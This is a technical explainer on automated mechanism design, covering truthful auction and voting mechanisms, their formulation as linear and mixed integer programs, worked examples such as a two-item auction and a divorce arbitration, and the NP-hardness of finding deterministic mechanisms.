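# Automated mechanism design: the scaling limits of mixed integer programming and the learned alternatives

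## What it means to compute a mechanism

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that deals with choosing rules. A designer wants rules that produce a certain result, such as high revenue from an auction, even though the participants hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. Theorists have mostly found such rules by hand, proving that one set works for a whole class of situations. In automated mechanism design (AMD), a computer instead solves an optimisation problem whose solution is a set of rules for one situation only. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed this approach in 2002 in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*.

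### One item and two bidders

A seller has one item and two bidders. Each bidder is an *agent*, and its *type* is its private information, which in this example is the most it would pay for the item. The two types are v₁ and v₂, and the pair (v₁, v₂) is a *type profile*. The seller does not know the types but has a *prior distribution* over them, in which v₁ and v₂ are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There are three possible *outcomes*, since the item can go to bidder 1, to bidder 2 or to nobody.

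A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the bidders' reports r₁ and r₂, true or false, into an outcome and payments. It consists of the probability xᵢ(r₁, r₂) that bidder i gets the item and the amount pᵢ(r₁, r₂) that bidder i pays. The two probabilities may add up to at most 1. A bidder with *quasilinear utility* cares about the value it receives minus the money it hands over:

U₁(v₁; r₁, r₂) = v₁·x₁(r₁, r₂) − p₁(r₁, r₂)

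This makes bidders risk-neutral and indifferent to what their rival pays. Conitzer and Sandholm call this assumption "quite unrealistic", but nearly all auction researchers make it. The designer's *objective* is usually either welfare, E[v₁x₁ + v₂x₂], or revenue, E[p₁ + p₂], where E is the average over the prior when both bidders report truthfully.

Why would they? A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC, also called strategy-proof) if a false report never pays, whatever the other bidder reports. For bidder 1 this means

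U₁(v₁; v₁, r₂) ≥ U₁(v₁; r₁, r₂) for all v₁, r₁ and r₂.

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) is weaker. Truth-telling has to be best only on average, against a truthful rival whose type follows the prior:

E[U₁(v₁; v₁, v₂)] ≥ E[U₁(v₁; r₁, v₂)] for all v₁ and r₁, averaging over v₂.

Bidders can also stay at home. *Individual rationality* (IR) requires that a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than that, so U₁(v₁; v₁, r₂) ≥ 0. This is the *ex post* form; the *ex interim* form requires it only on average over the rival's type. Finally, *regret* measures how far a mechanism is from being DSIC. It is the most that a bidder could gain by lying, given the other's report:

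regret₁(v₁, r₂) = max over r₁ of U₁(v₁; r₁, r₂) − U₁(v₁; v₁, r₂)

Regret of zero at every profile, for every bidder, is the same thing as DSIC.

Three payment rules illustrate the definitions. Under each rule, the bidder with the higher report wins. The last column shows the case where bidder 1's true value is 0.8 and bidder 2 reports 0.3.

| The winner pays | DSIC | BIC | IR | Regret of bidder 1 |
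|---|---|---|---|---|
| the other bidder's report | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| half its own report | no | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| its own report | no | no | yes | 0.5 |

Under the last rule, an honest bidder 1 pays 0.8 and gains nothing, whereas a report just above 0.3 would have earned it a profit of nearly 0.5. Under the middle rule, if the rival's value is uniform, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and earns r(v − r/2) on average. This is largest at r = v, so honest reporting is optimal, though it may not be under another prior. Under the rule in the top row, the second-price or Vickrey auction, honest reporting is optimal under any prior.

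### Why it is enough to search among truthful mechanisms

The *revelation principle* says that for every mechanism there is a truthful one that does equally well, so a designer can search only mechanisms in which agents report their types and gain nothing by lying. Otherwise the search would have to cover rules of unlimited complexity, including auctions with many rounds or with sealed bids that nobody expects to be honest. The argument assumes that participants in the original mechanism play an equilibrium, each choosing the best strategy for its type given what the others do. The truthful version adds what Conitzer and Sandholm call an "interface layer" in front of that mechanism. Agents tell the layer their types, and it plays the strategy each would have chosen. Outcomes and payments are the same as before, and lying cannot help an agent because the layer already plays the agent's best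 strategy when it reports truthfully.

The middle row of the table came about this way. In an ordinary first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, each bidder's equilibrium bid is half their value. Adding a layer that halves each bidder's report and submits the result as their bid makes the auction truthful, and the winner pays half their report.

The revelation principle makes truth-telling an equilibrium but doesn't rule out others. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives an auction with a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim a low value. Building the layer also requires knowing how the agents would have played, which may depend on the prior. Restricting the search to truthful mechanisms can therefore weaken the guarantee a designer can get across many possible priors. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, calls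 this loss the revelation gap. Standard AMD takes the prior as given, so the restriction causes no such loss there.

### The benchmark for one item, and its absence for several

The best auction for a single item has been known since 1981. In the example, the second-price auction and the auction in which the winner pays half its report both earn 1/3 on average. They earn the same because, as Myerson proved, revenue depends only on who gets the item at each profile and on how much utility the lowest types receive, so the seller has to change who wins to earn more.

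Myerson's argument runs as follows. If a bidder with value v wins with average probability Q(v), truthfulness forces its expected utility to rise with v at the rate Q(v), because it could always imitate a bidder with a slightly lower value. The seller must leave that growing surplus to the higher types. Averaged over the prior, a sale to a bidder with value v is then worth less than v to the seller, namely

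c(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is at most v and f is the density. This quantity later became known as the *virtual value*. The optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeps it if all of them are negative. (Where c does not increase with v, Myerson first flattens it.) For uniform values c(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. The best auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

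With reserve R, both bidders fall short with probability R², and the seller gets nothing. With probability 2R(1 − R), exactly one bidder clears the reserve and pays R. Otherwise both clear it, and the winner pays the lower of their two values, which averages (1 + 2R)/3. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, combine these cases to get expected revenue of (1 + 3R² − 4R³)/3, which peaks at R = 1/2. That reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 without a reserve to 5/12, but in a quarter of cases the seller keeps the item even though both bidders would have paid something for it.

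Nobody has found a comparable formula for several items and several bidders. Mikami (2026) explains in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* that even with one buyer, the seller can let the value of one item affect the terms for another, through bundles, discounts and lotteries. With competing buyers, who wins one item also changes what the seller can charge for the rest.

Exact solutions are known only for narrow cases. In 2017, Yao solved the two-item case for bidders who value each item at one of two amounts. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, extended the BIC solution to any number of items, and Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, did the same for DSIC. The first formula for independent, identically distributed continuous values came in November 2026, in Okada and Mikami's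 *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*. It covers two bidders and two items whose values are uniform between c and c + 1, provided that c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. The auction splits the items only if each bidder's value exceeds the other's by more than 1/3 on a different item. Otherwise both items go to the bidder with the higher total value, if that total clears a reserve. The textbook case, with values between 0 and 1, is still open.

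The kind of truthfulness required also matters when there are several items. For a single item, Myerson optimised over BIC auctions and found an optimal one that is also DSIC. With more items, requiring DSIC can reduce the seller's revenue, as Liu and colleagues note.

### What Conitzer and Sandholm proposed

Myerson had already noted, while checking a small example, that the design problem is a linear program when each bidder has finitely many possible values. Conitzer and Sandholm turned this into a general method and asked how hard the computation is. The designer lists the outcomes, the agents, a finite set of types for each agent, the prior, the utilities and the objective. The computer returns an optimal truthful mechanism for that setting. Their first paper left out payments, but *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's doctoral thesis, includes them.

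They expected several advantages over design by hand. The method does not need the classical assumptions, so it also works where payments are impossible or utility is not quasilinear. It can produce better mechanisms because it uses what the designer knows about the particular agents. It may also get around impossibility theorems. For example, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible outcomes gives someone a reason to lie under some preferences, but those preferences may not occur in the setting at hand. The thesis chapter adds that the method shifts the work of design from people to machines. The drawback is that the problem has to be solved again for every new setting.

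The chapter's examples partly support this. With one item and two bidders whose values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the solver returned effectively Myerson's auction, which makes no sale if both values are below 0.5 and otherwise sells to the higher bidder. A two-item example went beyond the theory of the time. Each bidder values each item at 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely, and a bidder with two high values gets a bonus of 2 for winning both. The computed auction earns 3.9375 on average, compared with 2.6875 for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximises welfare and charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others. The comparison somewhat favours the computed auction, because VCG is not designed to maximise revenue and is DSIC, whereas the chapter imposed only BIC and ex interim IR.

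The evidence that a computed mechanism can avoid a general impossibility result comes from an example in which two agents decide whether to build a bridge that costs 6. Agent 1 values it at 1 or 10, and agent 2 values it at 2 or 11. In general, no BIC and individually rational mechanism can guarantee both that the agents build whenever the bridge is worth its cost and that their payments exactly cover it. For these values, the solver found one that guarantees both. Under DSIC, the computed mechanism builds with a probability of only 0.67 when the values are 1 and 11, even though the bridge is worth its cost.

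### Linear programs, integer programs and branch and bound

A *linear program* (LP) is the problem of choosing numbers that maximise a linear objective subject to linear inequalities, and solvers can find its exact optimum in time polynomial in its size. With finitely many types, mechanism design fits this form because the unknowns are the probabilities and payments at each type profile, and all the conditions above are linear in them. The resulting mechanism may be *randomised*, meaning that it picks a lottery over outcomes at some profiles. A designer who wants a *deterministic* mechanism, with one definite outcome per profile, must force every probability to be 0 or 1. This makes the problem a *mixed integer program* (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. MIPs are in general much harder to solve than LPs.

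Solvers usually attack a MIP by *branch and bound*. In a small example from the thesis chapter, a seller offers items A and B to one bidder. The bidder wants only A with probability 0.3 and only B with probability 0.3, and values the wanted item at 1. With probability 0.4 the bidder is flexible and values either item, or both together, at 0.75. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an LP. The best solution to the resulting LP earns 0.9 by giving the flexible type A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and charging every type its full value. No deterministic mechanism can earn more than this.

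Next the solver takes a fractional variable, here the 0.75, and *branches* by fixing it at 1 in one copy of the problem and at 0 in another. If the flexible type always gets A, a bidder who wants only A can pose as flexible and pay 0.75, so the seller cannot charge that bidder more, and revenue drops to 0.825. If the flexible type never gets A, the seller does best by giving it B. The bidder who wants only B then gets the same discount, and revenue is again 0.825. Both solutions are deterministic, so the search ends with 0.825 as the proven optimum. In larger problems the solver keeps branching and discards each branch whose ceiling is no higher than the revenue of the best deterministic solution so far. This *bounding* often avoids most of the computation, but in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables.

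A *learned mechanism* is a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, that maps reports to allocations and payments. A training procedure tunes the parameters on sampled type profiles to raise the objective. Training does not prove that the result is optimal, and truthfulness may hold only approximately unless the form of the function guarantees it or a later step enforces it. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses a verification and repair procedure as this later step.

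Exact and learned mechanisms can be compared on three measures: *computing time*, *objective value* (mostly expected revenue) and *constraint violation*, which covers both regret and any loss that a truthful agent suffers by taking part. A revenue figure means little without the violation beside it. In the two-bidder example, charging each winner its full report would earn 2/3 if bidders were honest, compared with Myerson's 5/12, but it gives them a reason to underreport.

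## Writing the design problem as a linear or mixed integer program

An exact program starts from finite lists of outcomes, agents and types. The prior probability of the type profile t = (t₁, …, tₙ) is q(t), and agent i with type tᵢ gets utility uᵢ(tᵢ, o) from outcome o. Continuous values must be approximated by a grid of sample values, which introduces errors. Conitzer's thesis chapter, *Automated Mechanism Design*, gives a mechanical procedure for writing the rest of the program under the usual versions of the truthfulness and participation constraints.

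### Variables, constraints and objective

For each type profile t that the agents might report, the solver has to find

- x(t, o), the probability that the mechanism chooses outcome o, for every outcome;
- pᵢ(t), the amount that agent i pays, for every agent.

A payment can be a single number even when the outcome is a lottery. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions* that risk-neutral agents and a risk-neutral designer care only about the average payment, so nobody gains from randomising it.

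The first constraints make the x's behave as probabilities:

x(t, o) ≥ 0 and Σₒ x(t, o) = 1, for every t and o.

Truthfulness comes next. If agent i has true type tᵢ and the agents together report the profile r, its expected utility is

Uᵢ(tᵢ; r) = Σₒ uᵢ(tᵢ, o)·x(r, o) − pᵢ(r).

The true type enters only through the utilities, which are known numbers, and the reports enter only through the unknowns x and p. The expression is therefore linear in the unknowns. Writing t₋ᵢ for the types of everyone except agent i, the DSIC version has one inequality for each agent, each profile and each possible lie rᵢ:

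Uᵢ(tᵢ; tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(tᵢ; rᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

The BIC version averages both sides over the other agents' types and so needs only one inequality for each agent, true type and lie:

Σ q(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ)·Uᵢ(tᵢ; tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ q(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ)·Uᵢ(tᵢ; rᵢ, t₋ᵢ), summing over t₋ᵢ.

The weights are conditional probabilities because an agent may be able to infer something about the others' types from its own. Both sides use the weights for the agent's true type, since lying does not change what the agent believes. If types are independent, the conditional probabilities equal the unconditional ones.

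The participation constraints require Uᵢ(tᵢ; t) ≥ 0 at every profile t (ex post IR) or on average over t₋ᵢ (ex interim IR), where zero is the utility of staying out. Setting that utility to zero loses no generality, because adding a constant to all of one type's utilities doesn't change that agent's choices.

The objective is to maximise

Σₜ q(t)·[Σₒ g(t, o)·x(t, o) + Σᵢ pᵢ(t)],

where g is the designer's own value for the outcome. Setting g to zero gives revenue. For welfare, g is the sum of the agents' utilities and the payment term drops out, or changes sign if the designer counts money that leaves the group as a loss. Where money is impossible, the designer deletes the payment variables. Other requirements become further rows. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, for instance, makes the payments at each profile sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group. (Payments there run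 to the agent, which reverses their sign in every constraint.)

This is a linear program whose solution may be a randomised mechanism. To get a deterministic one, the designer replaces x(t, o) ≥ 0 with x(t, o) ∈ {0, 1}. The x's at each profile still sum to 1, so the mechanism selects exactly one outcome there. The payments remain continuous, so the result is a mixed integer program.

"Ex post" in the randomised program means after the agents know one another's types but before the draw. This matters in the bridge example from the previous section. When agent 1 values the bridge at 1 and agent 2 values it at 11, the DSIC mechanism builds with probability 0.67, and the payments in the solution are 0.67 and 3.33. If the designer collected those sums regardless of the draw, agent 1 would sometimes pay 0.67 without getting a bridge. Charging 1 and 5 only if the bridge is built gives the same expected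 payments and leaves neither agent worse off after the draw.

### One bidder and two items, worked by hand

The auction used to illustrate branch and bound is small enough to write out in full. The bidder has one of three types: α wants only A (probability 0.3, value 1), β wants only B (probability 0.3, value 1), and αβ is flexible (probability 0.4, value 0.75). There are four outcomes (nothing, A, B, both) and three possible reports, so the program has twelve probabilities, one for each outcome under each report, and three payments, one for each report.

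Let a(r) be the probability that report r brings the bidder item A, alone or with B. Let b(r) be the same for B, and let c(r) be the probability that the bidder gets anything at all. With a single bidder, DSIC and BIC are the same condition, and so are the two forms of IR. The program is to maximise

0.3·p(α) + 0.3·p(β) + 0.4·p(αβ)

subject to the probability constraints, three participation constraints

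- a(α) − p(α) ≥ 0
- b(β) − p(β) ≥ 0
- 0.75·c(αβ) − p(αβ) ≥ 0

and six truthfulness constraints

- a(α) − p(α) ≥ a(r) − p(r), for r = β and r = αβ
- b(β) − p(β) ≥ b(r) − p(r), for r = α and r = αβ
- 0.75·c(αβ) − p(αβ) ≥ 0.75·c(r) − p(r), for r = α and r = β.

As before, the solver's randomised mechanism charges every type its full value and gives type αβ item A with probability 0.75 and item B with probability 0.25. The solver's deterministic mechanism sells item A to type α for 0.75, both items to type β for 1, and item A to type αβ for 0.75. The table gives the bidder's utility for every combination of true type and report.

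| Mechanism | True type | Reports α | Reports β | Reports αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | α | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Randomised | β | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Randomised | αβ | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Deterministic | α | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deterministic | β | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Deterministic | αβ | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

In every row, the honest report yields at least zero and at least as much as either lie, so both mechanisms satisfy all nine constraints. The randomised mechanism earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. No mechanism can earn more, because 0.9 is the bidder's entire expected value and, under IR, the expected payment cannot exceed it.

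The deterministic mechanism earns 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.825, which branch and bound established as the optimum without lotteries.

The lottery helps because a bidder who needs A loses a quarter of its value by accepting it, while a flexible bidder doesn't mind which item it gets. Any probability of A between 0.25 and 0.75 earns 0.9, but 0.5 would be a better choice than the solver's, since a bidder of type α would then lose 0.25 by lying instead of breaking even.

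Lotteries can also give agents a reason to report truthfully when payments are unavailable. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with three outcomes. Agent 1 has two equally likely types, which value the outcomes at (1, 2, 0) and (8, 2, 0). Agent 2 has one type, with values (0, 0, 4). The best deterministic mechanism picks the second outcome for agent 1's first type and the first outcome for its second type, for an expected welfare of 5. If it instead picked the third outcome, agent 2's favourite, for the first type, that type would lie to get the first outcome and receive a value of 1 instead of 0. Using a fair coin to choose between the second and third outcomes for the first type gives it an expected value of 1, so it no longer gains by lying, and raises expected welfare to 5.5.

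### What the first programs produced

The first experiments, in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, used CPLEX 8.0, a commercial solver for linear and mixed integer programs. One concerned a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband or the wife, put it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse independently has a high attachment to the painting with probability 0.2 and a low attachment otherwise. Owning it is worth 100 to a spouse with high attachment and 2 to one with low attachment, and joint ownership is worth half as much. A spouse gets 0 if the other owns it, and both lose 10 if it burns.

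The table shows the mechanisms the solver returned for an arbitrator who wants to maximise the couple's welfare. The last column follows from the chapter's utilities, with the payments in the last row counted as a loss to the couple.

| Requirements | Both low | Only husband high | Only wife high | Both high | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIC, deterministic | husband | husband | husband | husband | 21.6 |
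| BIC, deterministic | joint | husband | wife | burn | 32.5 |
| BIC, randomised | husband 0.57, wife 0.43 | husband | wife | burn 0.45, husband 0.55 | 35.1 |
| DSIC, deterministic, with payments | husband | husband | wife, who pays 2 | wife, who pays 2 | 36.9 |

Burning the painting deters low types from claiming to be high types. Under the second mechanism, an honest low-type husband gets 0.8 on average. If he claimed to be a high type, he would win the painting from a low-type wife, worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, but he would also face a 0.2 chance of losing 10 when the painting is burned, which leaves him at −0.4. Without the burning, he would do better by lying. The third mechanism needs less burning, and the fourth uses a fee instead.

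The standard mechanism for this problem would be VCG. If o* is the outcome that maximises the sum of reported utilities, the loss that agent i causes the others, and therefore its payment, is

pᵢ = maxₒ Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(tⱼ, o) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(tⱼ, o*).

Agent i's utility is then the total welfare at o*, minus a term that its own report cannot affect. Honest reporting makes the mechanism maximise what the agent wants maximised, so VCG is DSIC, and it needs no prior. If payments do not count as a loss, VCG achieves the highest possible welfare, which is 37.3 in the divorce, and the designer needs no program. But VCG collects 5.9 from the couple on average, mostly because a high-type winner pays 100 when the other spouse is also a high type. If that money is lost to them, they keep only 31.4, against 36.9 under the computed mechanism. The prior helps here because it lets the program ignore the husband's report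 when the wife is a high type, a case in which his report rarely matters.

In an auction, the outcomes are allocations, and VCG for one item is the second-price auction. With five possible values, CPLEX reproduced Myerson's auction except that it spread the payments differently over the type profiles. BIC and ex interim IR allow this because they restrict only averages. The reserve of 0.5 was one of several equally good choices. On a grid, the virtual value is the value minus the gap to the next value times the ratio of the probability of a higher value to the probability of this one. At 0.5 that gives 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4/0.2 = 0, so the seller earns the same whether or not it sells to a bidder at 0.5.

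In the example with two items and two bidders, the computed auction earned 3.9375, compared with the chapter's figure of 2.6875 for VCG, though averaging over the sixteen type profiles gives 42/16 = 2.625 for VCG. The extra revenue comes mainly from bidders with two high values, who value the pair at 6 and pay 2.75 on average under VCG. In the computed auction, such a bidder pays 5.75 on average as bidder 1 and 4.5 as bidder 2. The seller can charge this much because a bidder who claims two low values never wins anything, so a bidder with high values gains nothing by making that claim. As a result, items sometimes go unsold, but an item that is sold never goes to the bidder who values it less.

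VCG's disadvantage shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With finitely many types and enough bidders, almost every winner faces a losing rival with an identical bid and so pays its full value, but three bidders are far too few for this to happen reliably. For three bidders with eight types each, some treating the two items as complements and some as substitutes, the solver found an auction earning 5.434. When one bidder wants both items and the other two want one each, this auction sells both to the first bidder if they are complements for it, and otherwise sells one to each of the other two.

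### When the mechanism has to be deterministic

Conitzer writes that a randomised mechanism would be unacceptable in many real applications, and Sandholm, in *Computational Bundling for Auctions*, lists randomisation among the features that make optimal auctions unusable in practice. Some of the reasons are practical. Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer, in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, studied rules for combining several people's ratings, such as reviewers' scores for a conference paper. If such a rule is randomised, someone has to make the draw at a definite time, and nobody may revise a rating afterwards, because a disappointed reviewer could otherwise change a score slightly in the hope of a better result from a new draw.

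Requiring a deterministic mechanism reduces revenue by 0.075, or about 8%, in the α–β example. It loses nothing in the three-bidder auction, where the solver's randomised optimum used lotteries but a deterministic mechanism earned the same 5.434. In both two-bidder auctions above, randomisation was allowed, but the solver returned only zeros and ones. A designer who needs a deterministic mechanism should therefore solve the linear program first. If the solution contains no fractions, it is also the best deterministic mechanism. If it does, its revenue is still an upper bound for deterministic mechanisms, and the integer program can improve on any known deterministic mechanism by at most the difference between that bound and the mechanism's revenue.

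In some settings, theory shows in advance that the optimal mechanism is deterministic. Thirumulanathan (2026), in *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*, considers one buyer with independent values for two items, where each value's density is positive, smooth and never decreasing over its range. The optimal mechanism is deterministic if the lowest possible value of at least one item is high enough. If only one item has a high minimum, the seller should price it at that minimum, so that it always sells, and offer the other separately at its Myerson price. If both minimums are high, the seller should sell only the bundle.

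Suppose item 1's value is uniform between c₁ and c₁ + 1, and item 2's is uniform between c₂ and c₂ + 1. If c₁ is below 1, selling the items separately is optimal whenever c₂ ≥ 2/(1 − c₁)². When c₁ = 0, this threshold is 2, and the optimal prices are 1/2 for item 1 and c₂ for item 2. When c₁ = 0.5, the threshold rises to 8. Bundling is optimal when c₁ and c₂ are both at least 1.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, outside the theorem's range, the optimum is still deterministic, with prices of 2/3 for either item and about 0.86 for both. The assumption about densities does matter, however. Thirumulanathan shows that when values have a bell-shaped density (a Beta(3,3) distribution) and item 1's minimum is zero, the separate-sale mechanism is not optimal however valuable item 2 becomes. This result does not settle whether the optimum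 there needs lotteries. Lotteries are needed for a buyer who wants only one of two items whose values are both uniform between c and c + 1, with c above 1, which is close to the situation of the flexible type in the α–β example. The theorem also covers just one buyer, so for competing bidders the designer still has to compare the two programs.

### Modelling mistakes that show up as odd solutions

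If the solver reports that revenue is unbounded, a constraint is missing. Without IR, the seller can add any amount to every payment, since truthfulness restricts only the differences between payments. Leaving out the rule that probabilities sum to 1 has a similar effect, because the program can then allocate an item with probability 5 and increase the payment to match. The thesis chapter doesn't list that rule because it is implied by the word "probabilities", but a solver needs it as an explicit constraint.

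A missing outcome is harder to spot. In another version of the divorce, the arbitrator runs a business and maximises fees, subject to DSIC and ex post IR. The computed mechanism burns the painting when both spouses are low types, and the arbitrator then has to pay each of them 10 in compensation. Calculated from the chapter's figures, the arbitrator earns 23.2 on average. If the arbitrator could turn the couple away instead of burning the painting, the same fees would bring in 36 on average, but the problem didn't include that outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm later required every problem with an IR constraint to include a fallback outcome worth zero to everyone.

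When a mechanism treats agents unequally, the usual reason is that the designer never asked for fairness. The DSIC arbitrator without payments always favours the husband, though always favouring the wife would do just as well. In the chapter's example of a boat that costs 1 and is worth 2 to an agent who can use it, the two agents have identical priors, but the mechanism always builds the boat if only agent 2 wants it and builds it with probability 0.5 if only agent 1 does. Jameson and colleagues found the same unequal treatment in a computed rule for two reviewers, where scores of 4 and 5 produced a 4 and swapping the scores produced a 5.

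The solution is to add equations that force the mechanism to treat the agents alike. In a randomised mechanism, these equations do not worsen the optimal objective value if the agents have the same priors and utilities and the objective does not distinguish between them. The designer can mix any optimal mechanism in equal parts with a version in which the agents swap roles, and the mixture satisfies the same linear constraints and achieves the same objective value. The equations also make the program smaller. In a deterministic mechanism, however, symmetry can worsen the optimal objective value. If two bidders submit identical reports for one item, neither can win it, so it stays unsold.

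A symmetric mechanism can still choose an outcome that pleases one agent and disappoints the other. To discourage such outcomes, Jameson and colleagues subtracted the gap between the two raters' utilities from the objective. The objective stays linear because the gap is a known number for each outcome. On a seven-point scale, with dissatisfaction proportional to the distance from one's own rating, this reduced the average gap from 1.49 to 0.88 and hardly changed total utility. With a utility function that rewards getting exactly one's own rating, it reduced the gap from 0.84 to 0.49 but raised the total loss of utility from 0.42 to 0.48.

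Strange probabilities in a solution often mean that several solutions are tied for optimal. One computed rating rule contained entries such as 0.9594 and 0.2202 but performed no better than a coin flip between the two ratings. The designer can choose among tied solutions by solving again with the objective fixed at its optimal value and a new goal, such as a smaller gap.

The most dangerous mistake is leaving out types that people may have, because the results still look normal. The constraints cover only the listed types, so a rule computed for one shape of utility function may reward lying if people's preferences have a different shape. Adding types for the other shapes restores the guarantee that lying doesn't help, but it enlarges the program. A familiar rule may then be the better choice. With three raters and a five-point scale, plain averaging did as well as the computed rules or slightly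 better on utility and equity combined, even when the last rater manipulated the average. This does not contradict the revelation principle, because the comparison assumed that the other two raters stayed honest even when lying would have benefited them.

Sandholm's 2003 overview, also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, responds to the complaint that computed mechanisms are long and unintuitive. It argues that agents need to know only that honesty is their best strategy. That works if they trust whoever tells them so. A reviewer can check an average in their head but needs a computer to check that a table of probabilities makes honesty the best strategy.

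## Estimating whether the program can be solved

Before writing out an exact program, a designer can estimate whether any solver will finish it by considering two separate obstacles. Integer variables make the search for a deterministic mechanism NP-hard, even with one agent. The number of type profiles also grows exponentially with the number of agents and items. Allowing lotteries removes the integer variables, but the resulting linear program still needs an entry for every profile.

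### Why deterministic mechanisms are hard to find

For many problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the input), but nobody knows how to find one quickly. The hardest of these problems are *NP-complete*, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Problems at least this hard are *NP-hard*, and all known methods for them take exponential time on the worst inputs.

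The theory addresses the yes-or-no question of whether some truthful deterministic mechanism reaches a given value of the objective. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that this is NP-complete for two agents without payments, under both DSIC and BIC, even if the objective is welfare. In a 2003 paper, also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, they showed that one agent with private information is enough to make the problem hard. DSIC and BIC coincide for a single agent, as do the two forms of IR, so the problem is hard under every combination of these requirements. It is also hard for any larger fixed number of agents.

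The table lists the results for one reporting agent, with proofs in Conitzer's thesis chapter, *Automated Mechanism Design*.

| Objective | Payments allowed | Finding the best deterministic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, including that of a second agent whose type everyone knows | no | NP-complete |
| Welfare, with payments not counted as a loss | yes | polynomial, using VCG |
| Any value the designer attaches to each pair of type and outcome | yes | NP-complete |
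| Revenue, with IR | yes | NP-complete |
| The designer's own preference among outcomes, with IR | no | NP-complete |
| The designer's own preference among outcomes, with IR | yes | trivial: choose the favourite outcome and compensate the agent |

The hard cases stay hard even when all types are equally likely, so the difficulty does not come from a complicated prior. If the designer accepts lotteries, the problem in every row becomes a linear program that a solver can finish in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, even if their types are correlated.

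The proof for the third row is short, and a small example shows how it works. It starts from the *independent set* problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to find the largest set of points (vertices) in a network such that no two are joined by a line. In the three-vertex path a–b–c, the largest independent set is {a, c}.

The path becomes a design problem with one agent, who has three equally likely types, a, b and c. Each vertex has two outcomes, a "target" and a "safe" outcome. A type values its neighbours' targets and its own safe outcome at 1, and every other outcome at 0.

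| Type | Target a | Target b | Target c | Safe a | Safe b | Safe c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designer earns 1 whenever a type receives its own target, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a mechanism gives two neighbours, a and b, their own targets. Type a values its own target at 0 and b's target at 1, so reporting "b" must cost at least 1 more than reporting "a" to keep a honest. By the same reasoning, reporting "a" must cost at least 1 more than reporting "b". No payments can satisfy both conditions, so two neighbours can never both receive their targets.

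Types a and c are not neighbours, so the designer can give each of them its target, give type b its safe outcome, and charge nothing. Types a and c get 0 whatever they report, and type b already has the most it can get, so no type gains by lying. The designer earns 1 for two of the three types, an expected value of 2/3, and no deterministic mechanism does better.

The same construction turns any network with N vertices into a design problem with N types and 2N outcomes. The best value in that problem is the size of the network's largest independent set divided by N, so a fast algorithm for finding the best deterministic mechanism would also solve the independent set problem.

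The construction also shows how lotteries avoid the difficulty. Let y_v be the probability that type v receives its target. For two neighbours v and w, adding their truthfulness constraints cancels the payments and implies y_v + y_w ≤ 1. On the path, the best lottery earns 2/3, the same as the best deterministic mechanism. On a triangle, the best deterministic mechanism earns 1/3, but a lottery that gives every type its target with probability 1/2 and its safe outcome otherwise earns 1/2. With 100 vertices, all joined to one another, the best deterministic mechanism earns only 1/100, while the same lottery still earns 1/2.

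In the last example, the linear program's upper bound on deterministic mechanisms is therefore fifty times too high. With bounds this loose, branch and bound can discard very few branches.

NP-completeness describes the worst inputs, and some deterministic problems are still manageable, including those with one agent and a short list of outcomes. For one agent without payments, the thesis chapter gives a method that searches over sets of outcomes the designer could offer. Each type receives its favourite outcome in the set, with ties broken in the designer's favour, so no type gains by lying. With 20 outcomes and 30 types, there are about a million sets to consider, compared with some 10³⁹ ways of assigning an outcome to each type. On random problems this search clearly beat CPLEX 8.0, especially when there were many types. On bartering problems, where an agent's value for a bundle was the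 sum of its values for the goods, CPLEX did nearly as well.

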